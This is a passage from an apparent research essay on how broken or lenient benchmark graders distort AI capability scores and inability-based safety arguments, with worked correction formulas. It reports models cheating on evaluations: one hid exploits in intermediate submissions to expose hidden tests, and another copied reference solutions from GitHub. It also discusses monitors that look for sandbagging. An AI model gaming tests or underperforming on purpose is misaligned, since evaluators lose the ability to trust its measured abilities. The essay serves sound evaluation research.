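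Four of those 15 submissions passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own and three had documentation problems, but only one got the core functionality wrong. The researchers estimated that passing submissions would need another 26 minutes of work on average, for tasks that had taken the original developers 1.3 hours. They concluded that automatic scoring may overestimate real-world performance. The sample is small, the people who estimated the repair times had not written the original fixes, and METR did not put much work into drawing out the agent's abilities. METR said the results were not an upper bound on what agents can do.

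For a larger follow-up, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR had four active maintainers review 296 code changes written by AI models. About half of the changes that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests would not have been merged, even after METR adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written fixes, all of which had been merged in real life. METR again did not claim to have found a limit on capability, because the agents had one attempt and no feedback.

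Lenient defects also outnumber strict ones in some benchmarks, but this does not show that automatic scores tend to overstate ability, or that a score below the threshold is therefore a cautious estimate. The main faults in those four submissions were missing tests, documentation and tidy formatting, and someone attacking a power grid needs none of these. In most of those passes, the model did have the skill the task was about. More importantly, the greater number of lenient defects does not show that strict ones are rare, or that they would not hide a dangerous capability.

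A much less prominent result in the follow-up is the one that bears on an inability argument. Maintainers also reviewed 31 changes that the tests had rejected, covering 27 issues, and found valid changes for only one issue. This is mildly reassuring about that benchmark, though with a sample of 27 issues the true rate could still be nearly a fifth.

### When false passes hide missed successes

False passes can still do harm by hiding missed successes. If a model has a true pass rate of 60%, and a test rejects 20% of its successes and accepts 30% of its failures, the equation gives a score of 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.48 + 0.12 = 60%. The score equals the true pass rate, so an auditor who compares it with other evidence about the model will find nothing wrong.

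Now the developer repairs the lenient graders but not the strict ones. The score falls to 48%. If T is 50%, the developer clears a model whose true pass rate is 10 points above T. The repairs were all correct and cut the number of wrong results from 24 to 12 per 100 tasks, but they made the test's verdict wrong when it had been right.

This is a serious objection to treating the asymmetry as permission to ignore false passes. It does not overturn the asymmetry, because the 12 missed successes were there all along, and they alone account for the false clearance. But it does mean that a developer who repairs lenient graders should look for missed successes before relying on the new score. METR's guidelines would help here, since reviewers who follow them would be suspicious of a change like the drop from 60% to 48%, even if nobody is gaming anything.

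METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max contains a mild version of the same problem. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Its main estimate was 2 hours 42 minutes. This treated as failures 14 runs in which the model cheated; counting them as successes would have given about 3 hours 48 minutes. The main estimate also included seven problematic tasks, which were ambiguous or assumed tools the agent lacked. METR reported that dropping these tasks raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes. The main estimate, which corrects only the false passes, is therefore 46 minutes below the estimate that corrects both problems, while the estimate that corrects neither is only about 20 minutes above it.

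None of this changed the conclusion. Even with the cheating counted as success and the seven tasks removed, the estimate was about 5 hours 15 minutes, which METR considered far from concerning. METR also noted that it had looked for broken tasks only among failed runs, which biases the corrected figure upwards. If the estimate had been closer to the threshold, the order of the repairs could have decided the result.

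Marking a cheating run as a failure can also create a false negative. A model that steals the answer has not shown whether it could do the task honestly. If it could, the failing score understates its ability, which is the kind of error that undermines an inability claim. METR (2026) met this problem in June when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. In some runs, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests.

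GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, which is far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure. Discarding the cheating runs gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data. METR did not regard any of these figures as robust. It instead used other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, along with the long-term trend in capabilities, to conclude that the model fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. That was better than picking the most convenient figure, though the other benchmarks may also have defects.

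Some people would count the cheating as success, since an agent that finds an unforeseen shortcut has shown some capability. Kirgis and colleagues reply that a benchmark should predict how an agent will behave in practice, and that a shortcut may stop working if the setting changes slightly. This seems right when the benchmark is meant to measure usefulness. The case for counting the cheating is stronger when the benchmark tests for a cyber threshold, because breaking into a grader is closer to the skill being tested.

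### Thresholds and baselines that share the defects

Unsolvable tasks may do no harm if the threshold comes from the same test. In the cyber template described earlier, evaluators set the threshold by measuring how people score on the proxy tasks. Suppose cybersecurity apprentices would solve half of the tasks if every task were solvable. If a fifth of the tasks are unsolvable, the apprentices score 40%, and the developer sets the threshold T at that score. Model B scores 48%, so it is correctly placed above the threshold.

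This works only if the defects lower people's and models' scores equally. METR's list of task bugs includes several that affect only the agent. For example, a website may block automated visitors, or people may rely on background information that the agent never receives. If the apprentices get around the faults and score their full 50%, model B, at 48%, scores below them and is wrongly cleared again.

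False passes can, as an exception, directly undermine the argument when they inflate the score used to set the threshold T. If leaked answers raise the apprentices' score from 50% to 60%, T rises with it. A model whose true and recorded pass rates are both 55% then falls below T, although it is better than an apprentice. This error occurs even though no successes were missed, because the argument in its simple form assumes that T is correct.

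The same exception applies when a developer compares a new model with an old one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. In such a comparison, the dangerous errors are missed successes by the new model and false passes by the old one, because either can hide an increase in capability.

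Comparing a new model with an older one on the same tasks removes much of the problem. When METR dropped the seven problematic tasks, its estimates for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and its predecessor, GPT-5, both rose by about 28%, so the comparison between them still held. But a relative claim establishes safety only if the older model was safe, and somebody had to judge that at the start. If they relied on tests the older model failed, the error from a missed success carries over to every later model that a developer clears by comparison.

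### False alarms and discounted warnings

Repeated false passes might contribute to the release of a dangerous model by making people less careful. If lenient graders have pushed three harmless models over the threshold, the committee reviewing a fourth may assume the graders are wrong again. Evaluators do care about excessive caution. METR (2024) aimed to avoid being "overly conservative" in its example protocol for testing autonomous capabilities.

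The concern is plausible, but it is about how people respond to results, not what the results support. A false alarm is also easier to discover. A developer whose model scores above T has a strong reason to read the passing runs and will often find the leaked flag or faulty grader, while one whose model scores below T already has the result it wanted and has little reason to read the failures. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) advises evaluators to treat a pass rate of zero over many trials as a sign of a broken task before concluding that the model is incapable. That advice is easy to neglect when making an inability argument, because zero is the most welcome result. The relative harm of the two errors affects where a decision-maker should set the threshold, but not the direction in which each error pushes the score.

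### Arguments that need a competent model

In some safety arguments, the developer has to show that a model is good at something. Clymer and colleagues' deference argument works only if the AI advisers are competent, and their example of a control argument assumes that a second model is a reliable watchdog over the first. The claim is now that p is at or above T, so the asymmetry reverses. In the table above, lenient tasks raised model C's pass rate from 40% to 52%. This would have caused a false alarm if C were a suspected attacker, but if C were a candidate watchdog with a required pass rate of 50%, the developer would have accepted a model that fell short of the requirement.

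An inability argument can also depend on a claim that a system is able to do something, and false passes can undermine that claim. To check whether GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had underperformed on purpose, METR used a monitor based on GPT-5 to search the model's written reasoning for signs of sandbagging. The monitor flagged seven runs, and human reviewers cleared all of them. The evidence that the monitor could notice sandbagging came from an earlier test, in which it caught 79% of artificial examples. METR called its evidence on deliberate underperformance weak and had other reasons for its conclusion. But if some of those detections were false passes, the monitor was worse than it seemed, and the lack of flags on the remaining runs was weaker evidence that the model had tried its best.

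## What audits have found about the rate of defective tasks

The more common defective tasks are, the more often missed successes will undermine an argument that a model cannot do something. Published rates of defective tasks range from zero to 68%, and much of that variation arises because auditors counted different things and divided by different totals.

### Shares of tasks and shares of failures

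In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, chosen because its model o3 had not solved them consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every issue any reviewer raised. OpenAI concluded that 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person.

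Those 82 tasks are 59% of the tasks that o3 often failed, but 16% of the benchmark. Quoting 59% as the defect rate of SWE-bench Verified overstates it more than threefold.

An inability argument usually also depends on the wrong-failure share, w, which is the share of a model's recorded failures that an audit attributes to the task or grader rather than the model. This share varies with the model tested. Suppose a model fails 300 of the 500 tasks, including all 82 flawed ones. Then w is at most 27%, and probably less, because a model that weak would have failed some of the 82 even if they had been sound. A stronger model that fails only 100 tasks, including the same 82, could have a w of 82%. As models improve, they pass more of the sound tasks but still fail the defective ones, so w rises even if the benchmark stays the same.

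The 16% is also a minimum, because OpenAI's reviewers did not examine the other 362 tasks. Since o3 solved those consistently, few of them can be impossible, but their tests may be too lenient. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified whose tests accepted wrong edits. OpenAI's audit covered only tasks that o3 did not solve consistently, so it mostly found faults that cause failures. In 75 of the 82 flawed tasks, the tests required implementation details or functions that the description did not mention.

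### Coding tasks before and after repair

OpenAI screened the original SWE-bench in 2024 for safety reasons. The ability to do software engineering unaided was a key part of the Medium level in the model autonomy category of the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking catastrophic risks.

OpenAI had 93 developers who knew Python review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 for how vague the issue description was and for how likely the tests were to reject a valid solution. OpenAI removed a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3 on either scale. At least one developer objected to the issue description in 38.3% of tasks and to the tests in 61.1%. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks because of these objections and a few other problems.

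The 68.3% figure is a poor estimate of the defect rate. OpenAI said the filter was probably overzealous. For example, if each of the three developers wrongly objected to 15% of sound tasks, independently of the others, together they would remove 39% of the sound tasks. The filter also missed many flaws, since all 82 flawed tasks in the later audit had passed it. The developers had to imagine how a test might reject a correct solution, often for a project they didn't know well, whereas the 2026 reviewers had the advantage of starting from tasks that a strong model kept failing.

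GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the 500 approved tasks. Only part of this rise can come from removing defective tasks, because the approved set was also easier. The developers estimated that 22% of the original tasks would take an experienced engineer an hour or more, compared with 9% of the approved ones.

To separate the two effects, OpenAI compared scores within bands of similar difficulty. If the new set had differed only in having more easy tasks, the scores within each band would have stayed the same. Instead they rose, most clearly in the two easiest bands, which had the most tasks. This is good evidence that the original benchmark understated what the models could do, but it doesn't isolate the effect of defects. The filter removed vague issues from every band, and a clearly described issue is easier to solve than a vague one even if both are solvable. OpenAI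 did not estimate how much of the 17 points came from each effect.

The scores also suggest that GPT-4o could pass some of the tasks that the developers rejected. If the 500 approved tasks are typical of those that survived the filter, GPT-4o must have passed roughly 8% of the rest to reach 16% overall, compared with 33.2% of the approved tasks.

In February 2026, OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. In July it audited SWE-Bench Pro too. An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. AI agents then investigated each flagged task in its working environment, and a researcher made the final judgement. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the 731. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI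 estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

This 30% is a share of the whole public benchmark, so the comparable figure for SWE-bench Verified is 16%, not 59%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both counts miss any defects there. The 30% also includes both tasks whose faults could hide a success and tasks whose tests were too weak to catch a wrong solution. Weak tests were the main problem in 4.1% of the benchmark according to the agents and in 9.4% according to the engineers. Leaving those tasks out of the count, the two reviews nearly agree, with 23% and 25% of tasks having faults that would tend to hide a success.

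At least some of the tasks with hidden or contradictory requirements can be passed. If none could, the highest possible score on the public tasks would be 75% to 77%, but the best models scored 80.3%.

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, then tried to repair the benchmark. They changed 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, a total of 480, or 66%. That is twice OpenAI's estimate, but it counts every task they edited or removed, and some of those may not have been defective. They counted a task as repaired if any of its own files changed, and for 223 tasks the only ones that changed were files used in grading, such as a script that now runs the relevant tests instead of the whole project's. Some of those changes prevented real failures, such as running out of memory, but others may never have affected a result.

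A narrower count from the same project is closer to OpenAI's. Dan and colleagues ran one audit that compared each task's instructions with its tests and another that examined why four combinations of model and software had failed. Together the audits flagged 200 tasks. After engineers reviewed every flag, the team edited or discarded 157 of them, or 21% of the benchmark. But a final pass over the whole set found 94 more tasks whose instructions left out something the tests enforced, such as an exact value or the order of a list. So 21% is probably too low, unless a good programmer would have guessed most of the missing details.

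The table sorts the 480 tasks by the main defect that the team fixed.

| Main defect | Repaired | Discarded | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instructions omit | 119 | 22 | Hides successes |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 | Hides successes |
| Fault in the grader or environment | 228 | 19 | Hides successes |
| Tests too weak | 1 | 33 | Creates successes |
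| Instructions give away the solution | 18 | 4 | Creates successes |
| Other | 15 | 6 | Unclear |

Of the 480 tasks, 403 have defects that make correct solutions fail, and 56 have tests that are too lenient. Among the discarded tasks, the numbers are much closer, at 46 and 37. This is partly because the team's rules let engineers add a missing sentence to the instructions, but they did not write new tests, so they discarded almost every task with weak tests.

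Some of the repairs provide direct evidence that the original failures had hidden an ability. Of 27 instruction repairs that Dan and colleagues followed up, 18 were to tasks that every system had originally failed. All the frontier systems now solve 15 of these. Claude Opus 5 and another model had also failed 44 runs because they edited a file that the grader also needed to edit, which stopped the hidden tests from loading. No run fails that way under the new grader.

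Claude Opus 5 now scores 99.4% on the repaired set, and each of the 642 remaining tasks is solved by at least one system. The increase from the earlier score of 80.3% does not isolate the effect of the repairs, because the two scores come from different models, 89 tasks were removed, and the new rules prevent agents from downloading the answers.

Edits were much more common among the hard tasks. Dan and colleagues picked out 51 tasks that at least two of five model families had failed, and later edited the instructions of 39 of them (76%), compared with 26% of all 642 tasks. The hard tasks got an extra round of expert review, which may explain some of the gap. Still, an inability argument relies on the tasks that models fail, so the rate among hard tasks is often more relevant.

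### Failed runs on web and desktop tasks

These figures are all counts of tasks, but Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured w directly by counting runs in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*. They took 150 public records of runs scored as failures, from five benchmarks for agents that operate a web browser or a desktop computer, and checked whether the agent had really failed in each.

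Two AI models from different companies judged every run from its screenshots, actions and written reasoning. They disagreed on about half the runs, either about the verdict or the type of failure. Two groups of people, who did not see the models' answers or each other's, then reviewed all 74 disagreements and a sample of 30 runs on which the models had agreed. For the remaining 46 runs, the researchers accepted the models' shared verdict.

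One audit concluded that 15.3% of recorded failures had been wrongly recorded (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 10.7% of all the recorded failures, the agent had done the task but the grader rejected the result. In another 4.7%, the task was broken because the request was impossible, the reference answer was outdated or the environment blocked the agent. There was too little evidence to decide a further 3.3%.

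Only the 10.7% are demonstrated successes. The 4.7% are missing evidence.

| Benchmark | Failed runs reviewed | Grader errors | Broken tasks | Wrong failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop) | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena (websites) | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena (websites with images) | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena (business software) | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| AssistantBench (open web) | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |

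The causes fit the way each benchmark works. WebArena compares the agent's answer with stored text and so rejects acceptable alternatives. AssistantBench sends agents to the live web, where they run into broken search engines and CAPTCHAs. WorkArena checks records and fields in a database, and the reviewers found no wrong failures there. But the samples are small. By the method Dong and colleagues used for their intervals, 5 wrong failures out of 23 is compatible with a true rate from 10% to 42%, and none out of 24 is compatible with a rate as high as almost 14%.

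Because the researchers sampled only failures, their figures don't measure false positives. Converting the figures to a share of all runs requires the failure rate. For example, if an agent fails 60% of its runs and w is 15.3%, about 9% of all its runs are wrong failures.

### Audits that found more leniency than strictness

Other recent audits have found the opposite. Zhang and colleagues, who needed reliable labels for research on automatic grading, tested the official graders of six benchmarks on solutions they believed to be correct or incorrect. They found errors in both directions but reported that the graders accepted incorrect solutions more often than they rejected correct ones.

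DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, uses handwritten graders designed to accept any working solution. Zhang and colleagues considered these graders the strongest they examined, but in 36 of 106 tasks, the graders gave full marks to a reference solution with a section cut out. In Agents' Last Exam, a set of professional tasks, the researchers ran test solutions against the graders and confirmed defects in 27 of 82 tasks. They also had an AI model read the graders' code. Of the 158 suspected faults that a second model tried and failed to refute, 91 made the grader too lenient and 29 made it too strict.

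One of the six, MCP-Atlas, is more often too strict than too lenient. Its grader is an AI model that should accept numbers within 5% of the right answer. The grader rejected numbers that were 4% off on 100 of 500 tasks and accepted numbers that were 6% off on 40. It also rejected a correct paraphrase of the reference answer on 47 tasks.

This is evidence that lenient graders are common, but the design makes overly strict ones hard to find. Most of the test solutions were deliberately wrong, and a wrong solution can only show that a grader is too lenient. Finding a strict grader requires correct solutions that differ from the reference. For SWE-bench Verified, the researchers used the original fix, an empty edit, and the original fix with a line missing. None of these could have exposed a test that requires a particular function name, because the original fix always has the right name.

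Zhang and colleagues also set aside tasks whose reference solution failed on their machines. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, the reference solution failed the task's own tests on 22 of 66 tasks, produced no verdict on 10, and could not run on one more because the environment would not build. They treated all 33 as problems with their own set-up, which may well be right and was sensible for their purpose. But if half the reference solutions fail in a developer's set-up for a safety test, a model's failures on those tasks are no evidence of inability, whether the fault is in the tasks or the set-up.

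Two audits of related benchmarks show how much an audit's findings depend on its method. Nearly all the errors that Kirgis and colleagues found in τ-bench's airline tasks would make a capable agent fail. Another group had already found many of the same errors, which makes the result more credible. Zhang and colleagues examined 146 airline and banking tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and found 57 graders that were too lenient and none that rejected a correct variant. But they made their correct variants by adding something harmless to the reference solution, such as an extra database look-up. This method can't detect a reference solution that itself breaks the airline's policy, which was the case in nine of the tasks that Kirgis and colleagues found faulty. The newer benchmark may also be better, and these results can't show how much of the difference that explains.

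A less common kind of defect can change more verdicts. In SWE-Bench Pro, strict defects far outnumber lenient ones. However, Dan and colleagues report that one frontier model copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved, and only 237 of those passes held up after they blocked GitHub. A separate repair of the same benchmark changed 186 of one model's passes into failures and only 15 of its failures into passes. One open network connection can create false passes across a whole benchmark, whereas a strict test usually affects only its own task. The 186 changes matter more for a leaderboard, but the 15 are the dangerous ones for a claim that a model cannot do something, and they are easier to overlook because the total score fell.

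Another piece of contrary evidence is weaker than it looks. In *ProbeAgent*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) built 347 new test environments to study why agents fail. They audited nine in which every agent had failed, and the reference solution passed in all nine. This appears to suggest that when every agent fails a task, the task is usually hard rather than broken.

However, the researchers had included an environment only if its reference solution passed and doing nothing failed. The nine results therefore confirm that the reference solutions still worked, but are weak evidence about benchmarks without such a check. Even with nine passes out of nine, the true rate of unsolvable tasks could still be nearly 30%.

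The same project has better evidence that a task can have a working reference solution and still be unfair. Over 1,451 rounds of building and checking, the reference and do-nothing tests eliminated 349 drafts. An AI reviewer then rejected 638 of the 1,102 that had passed, or 58%. Across all rounds, the reviewer's most common complaint was a shortcut that earned the reward, but it also found unstated requirements in the grader 255 times and instructions that omitted a necessary rule 220 times. AI models wrote these drafts, so the rates don't apply to finished benchmarks.

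Even after all this checking, a manual review of 20 randomly chosen admitted environments found that six had either a wrong expected answer or an ambiguous output format. Yet when Huang and colleagues sorted 940 diagnosed failures by type, only 1.9% were about formatting and 3.1% about the surrounding software. Agents apparently guessed the right format most of the time. If those two groups make up all the wrong failures, w is about 5% in a suite where 30% of the tasks may have a defect. This is the most encouraging result in any of these audits, and it comes from tasks that had passed unusually thorough screening.

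### Tests of cyber and autonomous capabilities

Results on coding and web benchmarks seldom determine whether a developer may release a model. There is less evidence about defect rates in the tests that bear more directly on that decision, and it is less exact.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial conducted by government AI institutes from several countries, with AISI leading the cybersecurity part. The institutes gave two openly released models, called Model E and Model F in the report, ten attempts at each of 79 capture-the-flag tasks from the InterCode benchmark. They also used a harder set of tasks called Cybench. Because the aim was to learn how to test agents, they looked closely at what had gone wrong.

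For InterCode, they searched each attempt's records for phrases such as "Service unavailable" and "Timeout", which can indicate a fault in the virtual machine (the simulated computer the agent works on). They found such phrases in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. Model E passed about 68% of its attempts and Model F about 57%, so the failures with these phrases make up roughly 4% of all Model E's attempts and 17% of Model F's.

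The search shows that something went wrong during an attempt, but not that this caused the failure. An agent can cause a timeout itself by running a badly chosen command, and the gap between 13% and 40% on the same tasks suggests that the agents' behaviour had some influence on the count. Even a problem that occurs in most failures may not explain them. In the same exercise, Model E had used up its token allowance, the amount of text it could process, in about 81% of its failures on Cybench, but doubling the allowance hardly improved its score.

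Two InterCode tasks provide firmer evidence. The instructions for one named the wrong file, and the report attributes four failures in ten attempts to that mistake. The other required a file from the internet that the virtual machine could not reach, and all 20 attempts by the two models failed. Someone at the institutes confirmed that the file was available in an ordinary browser.

That second fault may not have been an isolated case. An AI model that scanned the records flagged failures of internet access in almost every one of about 40 hard tasks, but in very few easy ones. Missing applications followed a similar pattern. The missing connection may have made those tasks hard, or agents may turn to the internet, and to tools they don't have, only after easier approaches fail. The institutes would have had to repeat the tasks with a working connection to find out which.

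Seah and colleagues judged that the tasks affected by such bugs were still solvable by other routes, and that more capable models would probably have solved them. They also acknowledged that the bugs may have caused success rates to be underestimated. Such tasks are defective even if they are solvable, because a model with the skill to find the flag might lack the separate skill of working around a broken machine. They advise checking that success was possible on every task, and considering whether to leave out tasks that agents repeatedly fail because of such bugs.

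METR's account of changes to its time-horizon tasks is the closest thing to a published record of repairs to a test of autonomy. When METR (2026) released version 1.1 in January, it removed 15 of the 170 existing tasks and updated 53. It changed the task definition in 40 of those updates and only the estimate of how long people take in the other 13. In total, it removed or redefined 55 tasks, or 32% of the old set. METR said most of the changes concerned tasks with confusing descriptions, scoring errors, or loopholes that let a model pass without doing the work.

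METR did not separate the 55 tasks with faults that hide successes from those with faults that create false ones, so the 32% figure doesn't estimate the rate of either. Some of the changes may also have been small. Even so, these tasks came from an organisation that mainly tests AI models, and the share it had to remove or redefine is about the same as the share of SWE-Bench Pro that OpenAI called broken.

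According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR usually runs a model six times on each task, restarting runs when the infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing. It then looks for runs in which the model cheated and checks whether the model had a large enough token allowance. Several people review the flagged runs before METR settles the score. The search for cheating will catch false passes. The description mentions no equally systematic search for correct work that a grader rejected, though METR does first try to remove spurious failures on a separate practice set.

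The scoring bug in HCAST, which understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%, illustrates how hard such errors are to trace. Kirgis and colleagues' source for the bug is a METR post on the social network X. The list of updates on METR's time-horizon page includes a statistical mistake corrected in March 2026 but not this bug. Kirgis and colleagues found a similar case in CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published research. Its graders accepted too narrow a range of numerical answers, which understated Claude Opus 4.5's performance by 17%. The source is again a post on X, by one of the paper's authors.

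Each of these two figures measures what one fault did to one model's score, so neither is a defect rate. Both faults were ones that someone noticed, and nobody knows how many similar bugs went unnoticed. The figures do show that a single scoring error can change a leading model's result enough to matter, including on a test used to assess autonomy.

In METR's data, an unsolvable task could go unnoticed among the tasks a model always fails. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it passed about a third every time, failed another third every time and had mixed results on the rest. Running each task six times doesn't show which of the consistent failures come from broken tasks, because a model fails a broken task as reliably as one that is too hard. METR gives broken tasks as one reason for not reporting the length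 of task that models complete 99% of the time. At that level of reliability, a few broken tasks would greatly change the result.

### How far the rates apply to private tests

Developers seldom publish defect rates for their private tests of dangerous capabilities, so outsiders have to estimate them from defect rates found in other tests. How well those rates apply depends on what caused the defects.

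The most common fault in SWE-bench Verified comes from reusing tests written for another purpose, and it is probably much less common in capture-the-flag challenges. There, the same person usually writes the instructions and plants the flag, and the grader can rarely reject a correct answer over how the model reached it. Applying the 59% or even the 16% from SWE-bench Verified to these challenges would assume they share a cause of defects that they mostly lack.

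Faults in the environment should transfer much better, because cyber tests need working networks, servers and tools, and a realistic one may involve dozens of machines. The InterCode results show these faults even in small challenges, where much less can go wrong. The live-web failures in AssistantBench are less relevant to a closed test, and WorkArena's clean result suggests that a closed system with well-defined records can be reliable. Biology tests that depend on human judges have other problems, which none of these audits measured.

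METR removed or redefined about a third of its tasks, despite the care it took in building them. For most of its tasks, it has successful attempts by people who generally had the same instructions and tools as the agents, which is better evidence that a task can be solved than a reference solution written by the task's author. Careful construction should lower the rate of defects, so a private test built with less care is unlikely to do better.

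Keeping a test private probably leaves more of its defects undiscovered. Thousands of outsiders looked at SWE-bench, but its flaws still took years to document, and many came to light because strong models failed in suspicious ways. The best evidence that each task in the repaired SWE-Bench Pro can be solved is that some model has now solved it. There is no such evidence for a test of dangerous capabilities if no model has passed it.

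A reasonable starting assumption is that between a tenth and a quarter of the tasks in an unaudited private agent test have faults that could hide a success. This range is a judgement, not a measurement. The low end allows for purpose-built tasks with simple graders, and the high end is close to what both of OpenAI's reviews found in SWE-Bench Pro. The share of recorded failures that are wrong could be lower, as in the carefully screened tasks of Huang and colleagues, or much higher if the model already passes most of the sound tasks.

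A developer can replace the assumption with its own figure with modest effort. The 23 engineers who worked on SWE-Bench Pro V2 spent a total of 404 hours, or about two hours per flagged task. Experts who can review a cyber range or a virology task are scarcer and more expensive than programmers, but these tests usually have far fewer than 731 tasks.

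## Correcting the score and widening the safety margin

A developer who knows that some tasks are defective can respond in two ways, both of which use the same arithmetic. The developer can correct the score upwards and compare the result with the threshold, T, or keep the score and require it to fall further below T.

Suppose a model passes 40 of 100 tasks and the threshold, T, is 50%. Its observed pass rate, q, is ten percentage points below T. An audit then finds that 15 of the 60 failed tasks were unsolvable.

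### Three treatments of 15 unsolvable tasks

| Treatment | Calculation | Pass rate | What it assumes about sound versions of the 15 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them as failures | 40/100 | 40% | The model would fail them all |
| Exclude them | 40/85 | 47.1% | The model would pass the same share as of the other 85 |
| Count them as successes | 55/100 | 55% | The model would pass them all |

All three rows follow from p = q + dr, where p is the true pass rate, q is the measured pass rate, d is the share of tasks that are unsolvable, and r is the share of those unsolvable tasks that the model would pass if they were repaired. The three treatments set r at 0%, 47.1% and 100%. The model reaches the threshold if r is two-thirds, which means it would pass ten of the 15 unsolvable tasks once they were repaired.

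Researchers who want to show that an agent is useful often choose the first treatment because it avoids overstating the agent's ability. *CURA* (2026) reports a test of a computer-use agent on 361 tasks. A provider's content filter stopped one run, and a programming error in the grader gave another a zero. The researchers counted both as failures and described their scores as conservative by one or two tasks. That is fair for a claim about usefulness, but an inability argument is weakened if the score understates what the agent can do. If 15 of 100 tasks had such defects, the score could be up to 15 percentage points too low.

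Excluding defective tasks makes sense if the defects are randomly distributed across tasks. It can mislead when defective tasks can still be passed and the auditor checks only the failures. Suppose 25 tasks have unfair graders, and the model passed ten of them and failed 15. An auditor who checks only the failures drops 15 tasks and gets 40 out of 85, or 47.1%, while dropping all 25 would give 30 out of 75, or 40%. METR's exclusion of seven problematic tasks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had this weakness. The bias can't arise when the defective tasks are strictly unsolvable, because the model can't have passed any of them.

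Counting all 15 as successes gives 55%, the highest score that repairing those tasks could produce, so p can exceed 55% only if some of the other 45 failures were wrong too. But 55% is a poor estimate, because it assumes that a model that failed 45 of 85 sound tasks would pass all 15 repaired ones. If the model had a 47.1% chance of passing each repaired task, independently of the others, its chance of passing all 15 would be about one in 80,000. Its chance of passing at least ten, enough to reach the threshold, would be about one in ten, which is too high to ignore.

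### Correcting from an audit of failures

Often nobody has a full list of the unsolvable tasks, but an auditor can take a sample of failed runs and work out how many the model really failed. The recorded failures make up a share 1 − q of all runs, and the audit attributes a share w of them to the task or grader. The missing successes are therefore (1 − q)w, and adding them to the score gives:

p = q + (1 − q)w

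With 60 failures, the model reaches 50% when w is 10/60, or 16.7%. Dong and colleagues audited web and desktop agents and put w at 15.3%. Their audit can illustrate the calculation, but a developer should not use their figures as its own because they come from different agents and tasks.

| Failures treated as wrong | w | Corrected pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grader errors only | 10.7% | 46.4% |
| Grader errors and broken tasks | 15.3% | 49.2% |
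| The same, plus runs the auditors could not resolve | 18.7% | 51.2% |
| Upper end of the 95% interval for 15.3% | 22.0% | 53.2% |

The second row, like the third treatment above, gives the model credit for every broken task. This puts its score at 49.2%, just below the threshold. Excluding the broken tasks instead gives 47.7%. Dong and colleagues found that 23 of 150 failures were wrongly scored, and 25 would have brought the corrected rate to exactly 50%.

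A difference of two judgements is well within the range of disagreement between reviewers. On the 104 runs that two AI models and two groups of people all judged, their values for w ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%, which would put the corrected rate between 44.6% and 52.1%. These runs included every case on which the AI models had disagreed, so the spread is probably wider than it would be on a typical sample.

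The formula treats every recorded pass as genuine. If two of the 40 passes were false, the rate in the second row would fall from 49.2% to 47.2%. Ignoring false passes can only make the corrected rate too high, so it is a cautious choice when arguing that a model lacks an ability.

Using a value of w from an older model is less cautious. Epidemiologists have an equivalent quantity, the probability that someone who tests negative really is healthy, and w is one minus that. The formula in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* becomes, in the terms used here:

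w = fp / [fp + (1 − g)(1 − p)]

As before, f and g are the false negative and false positive rates. If f is 15% and g is zero, w is 3.6% for a model with a true pass rate of 20%, 11.8% at 47.1% and 37.5% at 80%. A developer who uses a weak model's w to correct the score of its stronger successor will therefore correct it by far too little.

### Correcting for errors in both directions

A correction based on f and g avoids that problem, as long as those two rates hold for the new model. The measurement equation, q = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)g, rearranges to q = g + p(1 − f − g). Subtracting g and dividing gives:

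p = (q − g) / (1 − f − g)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator. With q at 40%, f at 15% and g at zero, it gives 40/85, or 47.1%. Excluding the 15 tasks gives the same result because it also assumes that the model loses 15% of its successes.

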